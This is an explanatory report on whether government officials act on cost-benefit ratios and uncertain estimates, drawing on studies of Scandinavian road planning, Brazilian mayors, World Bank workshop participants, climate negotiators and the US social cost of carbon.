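Norway's road plan for 1994 to 1997 contained about 120 projects, most of which had a cost-benefit ratio. A project with a ratio above 1 counted as worthwhile. In *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Nyborg (1996) interviewed all 16 members of the parliamentary committee that had considered the plan. The plan included 17 new projects with ratios below 1, and the only objection was from one member to one of these projects. Yet nine of the 16 members told Nyborg that cost-benefit analysis should carry a large weight.

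Their accounts help to explain the gap. Two members saw a ratio of only 0.2 for a bridge and tunnel to an island with 1,800 inhabitants, and took it as a signal to look more closely. One then let the project through because local people agreed that they wanted it. The other thought the project was too small to justify a conflict with the minister. This was a conceptual use of the ratio, because it affected how they saw the project but not what they decided.

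Some members also disagreed with the monetary values used to calculate the ratio. Nyborg showed them a proposed bridge whose largest benefit by far was shorter travel time, and nine of the 16 did not treat saved time as important. Someone who rejects those values has a good reason to ignore the ratio, so a weak link between ratios and choices doesn't prove that politicians were careless or cynical. The link in Norway has stayed weak. *Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (2016) describes the ratio as virtually uncorrelated with a road project's chance of entering the national plan.

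The Swedish government announced that cost-benefit results would count for more in its transport plan for 2010 to 2021. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, studied the 479 projects that had a full analysis. They had chaired the committee responsible for those analyses, which gave them some reason to hope for a positive result. Their ratio divides a project's net benefit by its investment cost, so a project is worthwhile if its ratio is above zero. The government committed to 90 projects at the start, and the road and rail agencies and regional bodies then chose the others.

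| Group of projects | Number | Average ratio | Share with a negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects with a full analysis | 479 | 0.41 | 43% |
| Chosen by the government | 90 | 0.45 | 39% |
| Chosen by agencies and regions | 152 | 0.91 | 24% |
| Added in case the budget grew by 15 percent | 74 | 0.21 | 43% |
| Left out | 163 | 0.01 | 62% |

The government's projects were barely better than a random selection, while those the agencies and regions chose first had about twice the average ratio. Planners used the ratio mainly to avoid bad projects. It strongly affected a project's chances when it was negative but had little effect above 1. The comparison is a little unfair to the politicians. Many of their 90 projects were already under way or ready to start quickly during a recession, so the politicians may have been keeping old promises rather than ignoring the new ratios.

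The planners said in interviews that the regional rail offices first asked for three to four times the expected budget, and the Rail Administration told them to find cheaper solutions. One planner thought the smaller versions kept almost all of the benefits and cost much less. The data include only these improved versions, so comparing chosen and rejected projects doesn't measure the improvement.

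Later Swedish research fits this pattern. Bondemark, Sundbergh and colleagues (2020) found that cost-benefit results were among the few parts of the official appraisal that explained planners' choices for the 2018 to 2029 plan. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) found that having to do an analysis seemed to make planners cut costs, but that a project's return did not predict whether politicians included it in the final program.

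*Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) compared road projects in Norway and Sweden. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which projects the government selected. In Sweden, the benefit-cost ratio strongly affected civil servants' choices, especially for expensive projects, but it affected politicians' choices only weakly, and only for small projects. Both governments favored regions where they had strong electoral support. Eliasson and colleagues also concluded that using cost efficiency as a final test seems to remove many poor projects early in planning. This is some of the best evidence that the hidden effect in the dam example is real, although Norway and Sweden differ in other ways that could explain it.

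The Swedish planners are the clearest case of officials using numbers the way defenders of cost-benefit analysis hope they will. But their managers also received a list ranked only by the ratio, with reasons for each departure from it. The planners may have followed the ratio partly because they had to explain every exception, so the institutional view may explain some of the result. In the Netherlands, Niek Mouter's interviews with politicians suggest that they use analyses more defensively, citing them to support their positions in debate.

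The British Treasury reviewed its Green Book in 2020, after critics complained that its methods steered investment toward London and the southeast of England. It concluded that officials relied too heavily on benefit-cost ratios and often failed to explain what a project was supposed to achieve. A second review, in 2025, found that officials still gave the ratio too much emphasis. These reviews support the view that a single figure crowds out other considerations, and they suggest that telling officials to look beyond it does not work quickly. However, neither review measured how many decisions a different ratio would have changed, and officials can discuss a ratio constantly but choose for other reasons.

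### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by randomly choosing which officials receive the evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil.

The first tested whether officials want research. The researchers gave 764 officials, mostly mayors, tickets for a lottery for a trip to the United States. The officials could keep the tickets or spend some to learn the results of a study of early childhood programs. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and they offered more for studies with large samples. Officials whose opinion of the programs improved then offered more for practical advice on running one.

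The second experiment tested whether research changes policy. The researchers randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor described trials in which such letters had increased payment. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited called the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

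Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. The researchers compared all invited mayors with all uninvited ones, because those who chose to attend may have been keener on reform. The implied difference between the two groups was about 4 points, which the researchers attributed to the 38 percent of invited mayors who attended. The 10-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points.

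This is the strongest evidence that giving officials research can change policy, and it supports the view that information improves decisions. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so a wish for reelection probably does not explain the whole effect. But reminder letters are cheap and have few opponents. The session may also have worked by bringing the idea to mayors' attention, and the researchers accept that a recommendation without evidence might have done as well. A trusted association of municipalities hosted the session and advertised Columbia and Harvard's involvement, so the mayors may have been responding partly to the source.

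The mayors also learned the results of actual trials. An economic risk model calculates the effect of preventing a harm that may never have occurred, and nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe. Officials who act on measured results may be slower to act on a model's calculations.

### Evidence that would separate the four views

Most of these studies record what officials chose but not when they decided, so the results have more than one possible explanation. A dated record of every option, including the ones officials abandoned, would help separate the first two views. If numbers improve decisions, the record should show poor options being dropped soon after the first estimates, whereas if officials mainly use numbers to defend decisions, it should show a preferred option first and estimates that later move in its favor. The American record of changes during OIRA's review starts too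 late to show either pattern.

A government could also run its own experiment at little cost. Suppose a transport ministry has 200 small road projects to consider. It could give officials the ratios for a random half at the start, and the ratios for the other half only after they had made a provisional choice. If the numbers influence decisions, the projects chosen from the first half should have better ratios than those provisionally chosen from the second. The ministry could also count how often the late ratios changed a provisional choice, and how often officials merely added them to the justification.

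Researchers could test the institutional view by showing officials identical estimates and varying only the source. Chen ran a similar test on members of the public, but officials know more about the offices they deal with. The Brazilian experiment could have tested this by attributing the same research to different sources.

The view that a single figure hides doubt is the hardest to judge from this evidence, because none of these studies compared officials given a precise estimate with officials given a vague one.

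## Do officials read the range or only the headline?

In a few experiments on how officials react to uncertain estimates, officials noticed the range and it affected their choices, though probably less than it should have. Many also kept their earlier beliefs after seeing the estimate, even when it came from 30 climate models.

*Seeing Uncertainty* (Lammers, Puimège and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking to record where civil servants looked as they read about a procurement decision. Readers concentrated more on the uncertainty that nobody could quantify when the text also expressed other uncertainty in numbers. The researchers had expected the numbers to distract from it. The numbers also changed readers' decisions, but not how confident they felt.

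### How much a new estimate should count

Researchers usually judge such reactions against Bayes' rule, the formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose an official thinks a program raises school enrollment by 2 percentage points, and then a study finds an increase of 5 points. The official should now believe

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

where k is the weight that the study deserves:

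k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study)

Variance measures how spread out the plausible values are. If the official's belief has a variance of 4, a study with a variance of 1 should get a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official's estimate should rise from 2 to 4.4. A study with a variance of 9 should get a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 9), or 0.31, and the estimate should rise to 2.9. The official should also become more certain. The variance of the new belief is the product of the two variances divided by their sum, so it falls from 4 to 0.8 after the precise study and to 2.8 after the vague one. These formulas assume that both the belief and the study's errors follow a bell curve.

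Variance neglect means giving the two studies weights that are too similar. An official who gave each a weight of 0.6 would estimate 3.8 after reading either one, which is too low after the precise study and too high after the vague one. The same mistake can therefore make people underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence.

### Same result, different intervals

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for variance neglect among 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organizations. Participants used sliders to spread probability over the possible effects of a program on school enrollment. They then saw the results of two imaginary studies and moved the sliders again. The researchers randomly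 varied whether the results were better or worse than each person had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. (A confidence interval is the usual way to show how far a study's result could be off by chance.)

Although the government officials knew less about the programs than the researchers did, they began with higher expectations and were more certain of them. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the groups reacted to evidence. All the groups tended to give good news more weight than bad news.

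The direct evidence for variance neglect is fairly weak. Participants distinguished too little between narrow and wide intervals, but this was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test. The answers were also very noisy. Only 55 percent of the weights that Vivalt and Coville calculated fell between 0 and 1, which means many people revised their estimates away from the new evidence or past it.

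Vivalt and Coville also estimated how far people misjudged the precision of new evidence, by adding a term λ to the formula:

k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study + λ)

λ is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule. The median was −0.99 for all participants and −0.89 for the government officials, so both groups typically treated the studies as more precise than they were. In the enrollment example, a λ of −0.99 raises the weight on the precise study from 0.8 to almost 1, and the weight on the vague study from 0.31 to 0.33. The gap between the two weights grows, so a negative λ means that people trust new evidence too much in general, not that they fail to tell precise evidence from vague evidence.

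Vivalt and Coville used these estimates to simulate a typical participant reading six new studies. The participant's 95 percent range for the program's effect would be 2.2 percentage points wide, 31 percent narrower than the 3.2 points it should be under Bayes' rule. Nobody in the experiment read six studies, and Vivalt and Coville warn against relying too heavily on the figure.

Participants' spending decisions are more informative. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. On average, participants gave 36 percent of the money to cash transfers. They gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more when the estimated effect of the transfers was one point higher, and 8.4 percentage points less when the intervals extended 5 points on each side instead of 2.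 Much of the money taken from cash transfers because of the wider intervals seems to have gone to research.

This is a problem for the view that a single figure hides doubt, because on that view a wider range around the same estimate should have little effect. It better fits the view that numbers improve decisions, since people who saw a vague estimate put more money into finding out. Vivalt and Coville calculate that participants would have cut the money for cash transfers by 14.5 points if they had fully understood the wide intervals. That calculation is rough because it assumes that dislike of imprecision grows in proportion to the variance.

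### Negotiators who kept their own forecasts

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 people from more than 100 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. Almost half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. Participants gave the probability that warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges if countries kept their pledges: below 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C, and above 4°C. Only 18 percent gave probabilities that added up to 100 percent, so the researchers rescaled the others.

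Participants then saw a path for future emissions and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. When they gave their probabilities again, 19 percent matched the models almost exactly, while 18 percent changed none of their answers. Most of the others moved toward the models, but not very far. On the researchers' measure of distance, the average gap between participants and models fell from 0.41 to 0.32.

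These results count against the view that officials accept a number because of the body that produced it. The models came from the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that governments set up to assess climate science. Yet participants rated the information's credibility at only about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. One difference from the Congressional Budget Office is that no rule required anyone in Paris to use the IPCC's numbers.

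Negotiators stayed further from the models than the other participants did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have avoided answers that conflicted with their country's position, even in a survey. They repeated the experiment with 113 business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a mock negotiation. The students started with similar beliefs but moved closer to the models, and a quarter matched the models almost exactly.

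Some participants may have had a better reason to resist. The researchers told them to take the emissions path as given, but people who negotiate about emissions for a living may have doubted that path and answered without assuming it. Bosetti and colleagues could not rule this out.

### Too much and too little

The workshop participants seem to have trusted new evidence too much, while the people in Paris hardly changed their views. This conflict comes partly from how the researchers defined a correct answer. Vivalt and Coville calculated how much each person should have changed their view, given how certain they already were. Bosetti and colleagues compared people's answers with the models' forecast, and argued that anyone without special knowledge of climate science should adopt it.

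The same official can overreact on one test and underreact on the other. If an official's belief has a variance of 1 and a forecast has a variance of 3, the official should give the forecast a weight of 0.25. An official who gives it 0.4 has overreacted by Vivalt and Coville's standard, but the new belief is still closer to the old one than to the forecast.

Vivalt and Coville's standard takes people's certainty as given, so it does not count overconfidence as an error. Officials are often overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 countries, who were attending advanced courses for officers and civil servants. The officials estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true, such as that NATO members spend more on defense than all other countries combined.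 Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only about 57 percent of the time, and those they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time.

Overconfidence of this kind would explain much of what happened in Paris. If the official in the enrollment example started with an unjustifiably narrow belief, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 4, correctly applying Bayes' rule would give even the precise study a weight of only 0.2. At the extreme, no evidence could persuade an official who thinks something is impossible, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. When the officials in Friedman's survey were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

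Variance neglect may also contribute. Thirty climate models are stronger evidence than two small studies, so people who give both a similar weight will underreact to the models and overreact to the studies. *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler whose title describes this pattern as "overinference from weak signals and underinference from strong signals". However, many climate models share some assumptions, so 30 models contain less information than 30 independent studies would, and a cautious reader in Paris could reasonably have given them less than full weight.

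People also differed a great deal within each experiment. Many of Vivalt and Coville's participants either ignored the studies or adopted their result outright, much as in Paris, so the weights clustered around 0 and 1. People who already knew the research on a program usually changed their views less, which explains some of the difference.

Among the people in Paris who were not negotiators, the more confident ones also stayed further from the models. Confidence made no difference among negotiators, and even those who admitted they were unsure stayed far from the models. This suggests that having a position to defend can keep officials from moving toward the models as much as certainty does, which fits Porter's theory that officials use numbers to defend decisions. An official who has not yet taken a position on a subject will probably react more like the students.

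### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Intelligence agencies often describe probabilities in words, partly because they worry that "65 percent" sounds more scientific than it is and will make officials too bold. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on 407 people at two American military colleges, most of them officers. The participants read fictional proposals, such as a mission to rescue three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and others read that there was a 65 percent chance. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

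Reading numbers instead of words did not make officials bolder, and it made them more cautious about one version of the hostage rescue. At one college, all 199 participants read that version. Average support for the mission was 5.33 among those who read words and 4.52 among those who read numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the other college, 208 participants read three different proposals. Numbers made no clear difference to their support for acting overall, but reduced support for the same version of the rescue.

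Friedman and colleagues did not establish why. One possibility is that numbers are easier to combine. The proposal gave a 65 percent chance that the hostages were at the site and an 80 percent chance of getting them out alive if they were, which makes a 52 percent chance of success. The mission sounds more likely to succeed when those two chances are described only as "likely" and "very likely."

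Officials did worse with numbers when they had to estimate probabilities themselves. In a second experiment, officials who answered in percentages gave more extreme answers than those who chose from seven phrases, and their accuracy score was 14 percent worse. The gap came mostly from the least accurate officials, and among the more accurate half it was too small to be statistically significant. Numerical probabilities may therefore cause fewer errors when officials read them in a report than when untrained analysts have to produce them.

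### When a wider range is worse news

A wide range can be a reason to spend less or more, depending on what is uncertain. The workshop participants gave less money to a program whose benefits were uncertain. When the harm is uncertain, a wider range often means a greater chance of the worst outcomes, which strengthens the case for preventing them.

Freeman and colleagues worked this out for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In their model, the amount a policymaker would pay to prevent climate damage rises with the mean squared plus the variance, so a higher estimate or a wider range strengthens the case for action. The IPCC's likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C in its 2013 report and 2.5 to 4°C in its 2021 report. The table compares what the two reports imply with the beliefs of an imaginary skeptical policymaker who reads only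 one of them.

| Belief about climate sensitivity | Mean, °C | Standard deviation, °C | Mean squared plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC report of 2013 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| IPCC report of 2021 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Skeptic before reading | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Skeptic after the 2013 report | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Skeptic after the 2021 report | 3.1 | 0.7 | 10.1 |

Someone who accepts the IPCC's figures should be less willing to pay after the 2021 report than after the 2013 one, because the range is narrower and the mean barely changed. The skeptic, however, expects more warming after the 2013 report but has so much less doubt about extreme warming that they become slightly less willing to pay. The 2021 report makes them more willing.

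This is a theoretical result, and Freeman and colleagues did not test it on officials. But it shows that an official who accepts a higher estimate and still refuses to act may have understood the range. It also shows that treating every wide range as weak evidence, and so as a reason to spend less, may work for ordinary programs but could lead officials to underestimate the value of protection against a very uncertain catastrophe. Waiting for better evidence can still be sensible if the delay does little damage and the harm is not close.

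### Layout, calculators and two minutes of training

Officials can also misjudge the size of an effect when it is presented without any uncertainty. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 mostly senior US federal employees for the highest price at which they would fund imaginary programs. The programs differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed something people ultimately care about, such as health, or only an early step toward it, such as clicks on an advertisement.

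When a program's impact rose by 1 percent, the value officials placed on it rose by only about 0.33 percent. At that rate, a program with ten times the impact is worth about twice as much to them, and one with a thousand times the impact is worth about ten times as much. Officials responded even less to the number of people reached, valuing a program for ten times as many people less than twice as highly. If officials read risk models in the same way, they will respond far too little to the difference between a disaster that kills thousands and one that kills millions.

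Officials might have good reasons for such answers, since a department has a limited budget and may see some value in starting a program whatever its size. But Toma and Bell found that officials responded more strongly to impact when they saw two versions of a program side by side, or when a calculator turned each price into an annual cost per person helped. The calculator only did arithmetic with figures already on the page, so difficulty making the comparison was at least part of the problem.

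Several of these research teams tested ways to present estimates better.

| Change | Who saw it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a program side by side | US federal employees | Ten times the impact was worth about 3.9 times as much, up from 2.1 |
| A calculator showing annual cost per person helped | US federal employees | Ten times the impact was worth about 3.4 times as much, up from 2.1 |
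| Every model's forecast, as well as the mean and range | People at the Paris conference | More answers moved toward the models, but other measures showed no clear effect |
| The middle half of the distribution, as well as a confidence interval | World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank participants | People gave new information more weight |
| Sample sizes instead of confidence intervals | Online workers | People distinguished better between precise and vague studies |
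| Two minutes of reading about other officials' overconfidence | National security officials | Accuracy improved slightly |

The sample-size result is promising because confidence intervals confuse people. Vivalt and Coville's online workers, who could buy study results with tokens, offered more for a 99 percent interval than for the 95 percent interval from the same data, although the two contain the same information. They offered about 22 tokens for the most precise result and 17 for the least precise, when someone following Bayes' rule would have offered about 40 and 5. When they saw sample sizes instead of intervals, they offered 26 and 15. Nobody has repeated this test with officials, but the Brazilian mayors whom Hjort and colleagues studied also offered more for larger studies. An economic risk model has no sample size, so its developers would need another simple way to convey how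 much evidence they have.

A format that makes people give an estimate more weight helps only if they were giving it too little. Showing every model's forecast might help a stubborn negotiator but could mislead someone who already trusts weak evidence too much. In Paris, this format also did not improve answers about warming above 4°C, the outcome closest to a catastrophe.

In the two-minute training, Friedman showed a randomly chosen group of officials how overconfident earlier participants had been. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability that someone gives and the truth, so lower scores are better. The trained group scored 0.274 and the others 0.291. Almost all of the improvement came from giving less certain answers. Answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.250, so even the trained officials did worse on average than if they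 had done that. Each official took the survey only once, so Friedman could not tell whether the effect lasted.

### From a questionnaire to a ministry

Some of these samples probably make officials look better than they are. Only 31 percent of eligible people at Vivalt and Coville's main workshops completed the survey, mostly because the breaks were short, and everyone there had chosen to attend a week-long event about evaluating programs. Only 13 percent of the federal employees Toma and Bell invited took part. Toma and Bell also listed each program's scale and duration in separate bullet points, which real briefing notes may not do. Friedman's survey is more representative because more than 90 percent of most classes took it.

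In other ways, the surveys may make officials look worse. Participants answered quickly and had little reason to try hard, whereas real estimates usually pass through several people. Friedman notes that Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit and found them underconfident, the opposite of his own result. Review by colleagues may correct overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. But groups of like-minded people can become more extreme, so more review does not always help.

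The stakes in these experiments were much lower than in government, because an official who changed an answer did not have to explain the change to a minister, a court or a foreign delegation. If negotiators defended their positions even in a survey, public pressure would probably make them more stubborn. None of the experiments was about AI, and none tested how officials react to a small chance of a loss so large that it dominates the average, which catastrophe models often produce.

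Senior officials often rely on briefings from people like those in Vivalt and Coville's sample, so a range can affect a minister's decision only if an adviser keeps it in the note. Researchers have tested how officials react to seeing a range, but these experiments did not track whether advisers passed the range on to ministers.

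## The social cost of carbon, 2008 to 2026

The social cost of carbon shows what can happen when officials use a range outside an experiment. In 2010 the US government published four values for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide and asked agencies to consider all of them, but the central value of $21 got most of the attention. Later administrations lowered the figure to a few dollars, raised it to $190, and then told agencies to stop using any figure in almost all cases. Two economists found that the number rarely changed any rules in its first five years.

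### How a ton of carbon gets a price

The 2010 values came from a working group of twelve White House offices and agencies. Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton (2011), who had worked on the calculation, explain it in *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings*. The analyst first feeds a projection of the world's emissions, population and output up to 2300 into an integrated assessment model, which calculates the temperature and people's consumption in each year. The analyst then adds a little more carbon dioxide in one year, such as 2010, and runs the model again. The damage in each later year is the difference in consumption between the two runs. Finally, the analyst discounts each year's damage back to 2010 and adds it all up.

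The group used three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, which give different estimates of the harm from warming. In FUND, warming of up to about 3°C benefits the world overall, partly because extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. DICE and PAGE include possible catastrophes, which FUND leaves out, and produce much larger losses. The table averages each model's results over the five projections of growth and emissions that the group used.

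| Value of a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars | 5 percent discount rate | 3 percent | 2.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 9 | 28 | 42 |
| PAGE | 7 | 30 | 49 |
| FUND | −1 | 6 | 14 |
| Average of the three | 5 | 21 | 35 |

Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2.5 percent makes the average more than seven times as large, even though emissions, warming and damage stay the same. Much of the damage comes generations later, when the rate matters most. The group chose 3 percent as its central rate because it was close to what savers earn on safe investments after tax. It included 5 percent in case climate damage is largest when the economy is doing well, and 2.5 percent because nobody knows how interest rates will change over centuries.

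With three models, five projections and three discount rates, the group had 45 distributions. Greenstone and colleagues call this "clearly too many" to inform policy. The group weighted the models and projections equally and combined the distributions into one for each discount rate. At 3 percent, the combined distribution contained 150,000 results. Its median was $14, and 90 percent of the results lay between −$9 and $65. A minority of very high results raised the mean to $21.

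The group published the three means, $5, $21 and $35, and added the $65 figure to represent unlikely but severe damage. The three means differ because they use different discount rates, and only the $65 figure reflects how uncertain the damage is at a given rate. The four values are easy to misread as a range from the lowest plausible damage to the highest.

### From $21 to $190

Agencies began pricing carbon regularly after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the Department of Transportation could not ignore the value of cutting emissions. At first each agency chose its own figures, which ranged from $0 to $159 a ton according to GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon set out to replace them with common values, and its *Technical Support Document* (2010) lists several of the agencies' earlier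 figures.

| Year | Who chose the value | Dollars per ton | Price level | Year of emissions | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Transportation, proposed rule | 7 | 2006 | 2011 | US |
| 2008 | Energy | 0 to 20 | 2007 | 2007 | US |
| 2008 | EPA, preliminary | 40 or 68 | 2006 | 2007 | World |
| 2009 | Transportation, final fuel economy rule | 2 and 33 | 2007 | 2007 | US and world |
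| 2009 | Working group, interim | 19 | 2006 | 2007 | World |
| 2010 | Working group | 21 | 2007 | 2010 | World |
| 2016 | Working group | 50 | 2018 | 2020 | World |
| 2019 | EPA | 7 | 2018 | 2020 | US |
| 2021 | Working group, interim | 51 | 2020 | 2020 | World |
| 2023 | EPA | 190 | 2020 | 2020 | World |

From 2009 on, the table gives only the middle or most quoted value. The group got the 2009 value of $19 by averaging published estimates at two discount rates, which gave $5 and $33, and taking the midpoint, so no model produced the $19 itself. The group also published $10 and $55 to allow for uncertainty about the discount rate.

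The value rises over time even if nobody changes the method, because a ton emitted later does more harm to a world that is already warmer. The 2010 document put the central value at $26 for emissions in 2020. In 2013 the group kept the same discount rates and projections but switched to newer versions of the three models, which raised its values by at least half and brought the value for 2020 to $50 in 2018 dollars.

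President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017 and told agencies to follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4. EPA then calculated new values with the same three models but changed two assumptions. It counted only damage within the United States, which cut the value from $50 to $7 at a 3 percent discount rate. It also replaced the 2.5 and 5 percent discount rates with a 7 percent rate, which reduced the value to about $1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

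There are reasonable arguments both for counting only domestic damage and for counting damage worldwide. Circular A-4 says an analysis should focus on effects on Americans, as most American cost-benefit analyses do. The working group had counted damage worldwide because a ton of carbon dioxide does harm everywhere, and because the United States needs other countries to cut their emissions too. It also had little confidence in domestic figures. It estimated the American share of the damage at 7 to 10 percent by one method and about 23 percent by another, so a domestic version of its $21 estimate could have been from about $1.50 to $5.

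Officials also had more freedom than the new figures suggested. OMB staff told GAO that the circular gives agencies broad latitude to report global effects and use other discount rates if they explain why. EPA itself reported global values in a separate test of its assumptions. For emissions between 2025 and 2035, these were $55 to $66 in 2018 dollars, the same as the Obama administration's.

President Biden brought back the group in 2021, and it adjusted the old values for inflation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Social Cost of Carbon Gets an Interim Update* gives the results as $51 with a discount rate of 3 percent and $76 with 2.5 percent. In 2023 EPA published its own estimates, based on new models and advice from the National Academies. Its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* puts the damage at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $190 with 2 percent and $340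 with 1.5 percent.

The increase from $51 to $190 came partly from new research and partly from a lower discount rate. At a 2.5 percent discount rate, the value rose by $44, from $76 to $120, mainly because of the new models. The other $95 came from lowering the middle rate from 3 to 2 percent. This split is rough, because EPA's rates start at the stated level and decline over time. Most of the change reflected how much weight the government gave to future people's losses, but newspaper readers could easily have thought that scientists had found climate change to be almost four times as harmful.

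By then the government was also using the number outside regulation. In September 2023 Biden told agencies to consider it in budgets, purchasing, grants, fines and environmental reviews, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)*. That December the working group told agencies to use whichever of the recent estimates they thought best suited the decision, so they no longer had to use the same value.

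### One value or four

The working group stressed "the importance and value of considering the full range", but it also labeled one value as central, which made the others easy to skip. Greenstone and colleagues, who had helped write that advice, used only the central value to show how carbon could affect a decision.

Their example was the 2010 rule on cars' fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions. The new technology would cost $346 billion and bring $278 billion in benefits other than lower emissions, a net loss of $68 billion. Counting the value of lower emissions added $177 billion in benefits, for a net gain of $108 billion. The rule would break even if carbon was worth about 39 percent of its central value. The $5 series stays below that share in every year up to 2050, so the rule would have shown a net loss at the group's lowest value and a net gain at the other three. An official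 who saw only the central value would not have learned that the result depended on the discount rate.

The example leaves out drivers' fuel savings because economists disagree about how much car buyers already consider them. The agencies did count them, at more than $1.5 trillion, which was enough for the rule's benefits to exceed its costs whatever the social cost of carbon.

Under the first Trump administration, agencies differed in how many values they showed. EPA tested both global damage and a lower discount rate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel economy standards, initially tested only other discount rates, and the Bureau of Land Management tested no other values for methane. Officials told GAO that these tests were not the basis for their proposals. The Department of Energy, by contrast, largely followed the disbanded group's approach in efficiency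 standards it published in January 2020, with global as well as domestic values and all the old discount rates. This suggests that an established method can stay in use for a while after the group behind it is disbanded.

Journalists usually gave one number for each administration. The Hill's *Trump administration has been underestimating costs of carbon pollution, government watchdog finds* contrasted $50 with $7. In 2025 the New York Times reporter Lisa Friedman gave $42 for Obama, less than $5 for Trump and $190 for Biden. The $42 is the same estimate as the $50 and the $51, but in 2007 dollars. The $190 is in 2020 dollars, so comparing it directly with the $42 overstates the increase.

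Courts have mostly avoided choosing a value. In 2016 an appeals court upheld the Department of Energy's use of the social cost of carbon in standards for refrigeration equipment. But in February 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the Biden administration's values and told it to return to counting only domestic damage and using the earlier discount rates. An appeals court suspended that ruling within five weeks and dismissed the case in 2023. It held that the states that had sued could not show any harm, because Biden's executive order did not require agencies to use the values in any particular rule. Another appeals court had already dismissed a similar case.

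### Did the number change any rules?

Hahn and Ritz (2013), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, reviewed every major federal rule that priced carbon between May 2008 and April 2013. The 36 rules came from EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation and contained 53 cost-benefit analyses. More than half set energy efficiency standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors. Hahn and Ritz recalculated each result without the benefits of reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

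At a 3 percent discount rate, benefits exceeded costs in 50 of the 53 analyses, with or without the social cost of carbon. In the other three, which concerned pollution from boilers and power plants, costs exceeded benefits either way, and EPA appears to have gone ahead because the law required it to. The three rules that agencies wrote specifically to limit greenhouse gases, all for vehicles, saved so much fuel that their benefits exceeded their costs even without counting carbon.

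Carbon still averaged 14 percent of net benefits across the 50 positive analyses, with a range of −2 to 70 percent. (It was negative when a rule slightly increased energy use.) But the other benefits usually exceeded the costs on their own. When Hahn and Ritz discounted everything except carbon at 7 percent, counting carbon changed the sign of one result, turning a $3 million loss from standards for a class of drink vending machines into a $9 million gain. They also split some rules into 72 parts, and carbon decided the result for only two of them.

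The social cost of carbon had more effect on comparisons between versions of a rule. For 43 policies, the agency had published figures for at least one option it rejected. Including carbon changed which option had the highest net benefits in 12 of the 43, and the agency chose the new top option in six of those 12. Hahn and Ritz then estimated how often carbon had changed a decision. Agencies chose the top option 58 percent of the time and any given lower-ranked option about 11 percent of the time, so ranking first seemed to raise an option's chance of being chosen by 47 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 28 percent of cases in which carbon changed the top option gives 13 percent, or about one decision in eight.

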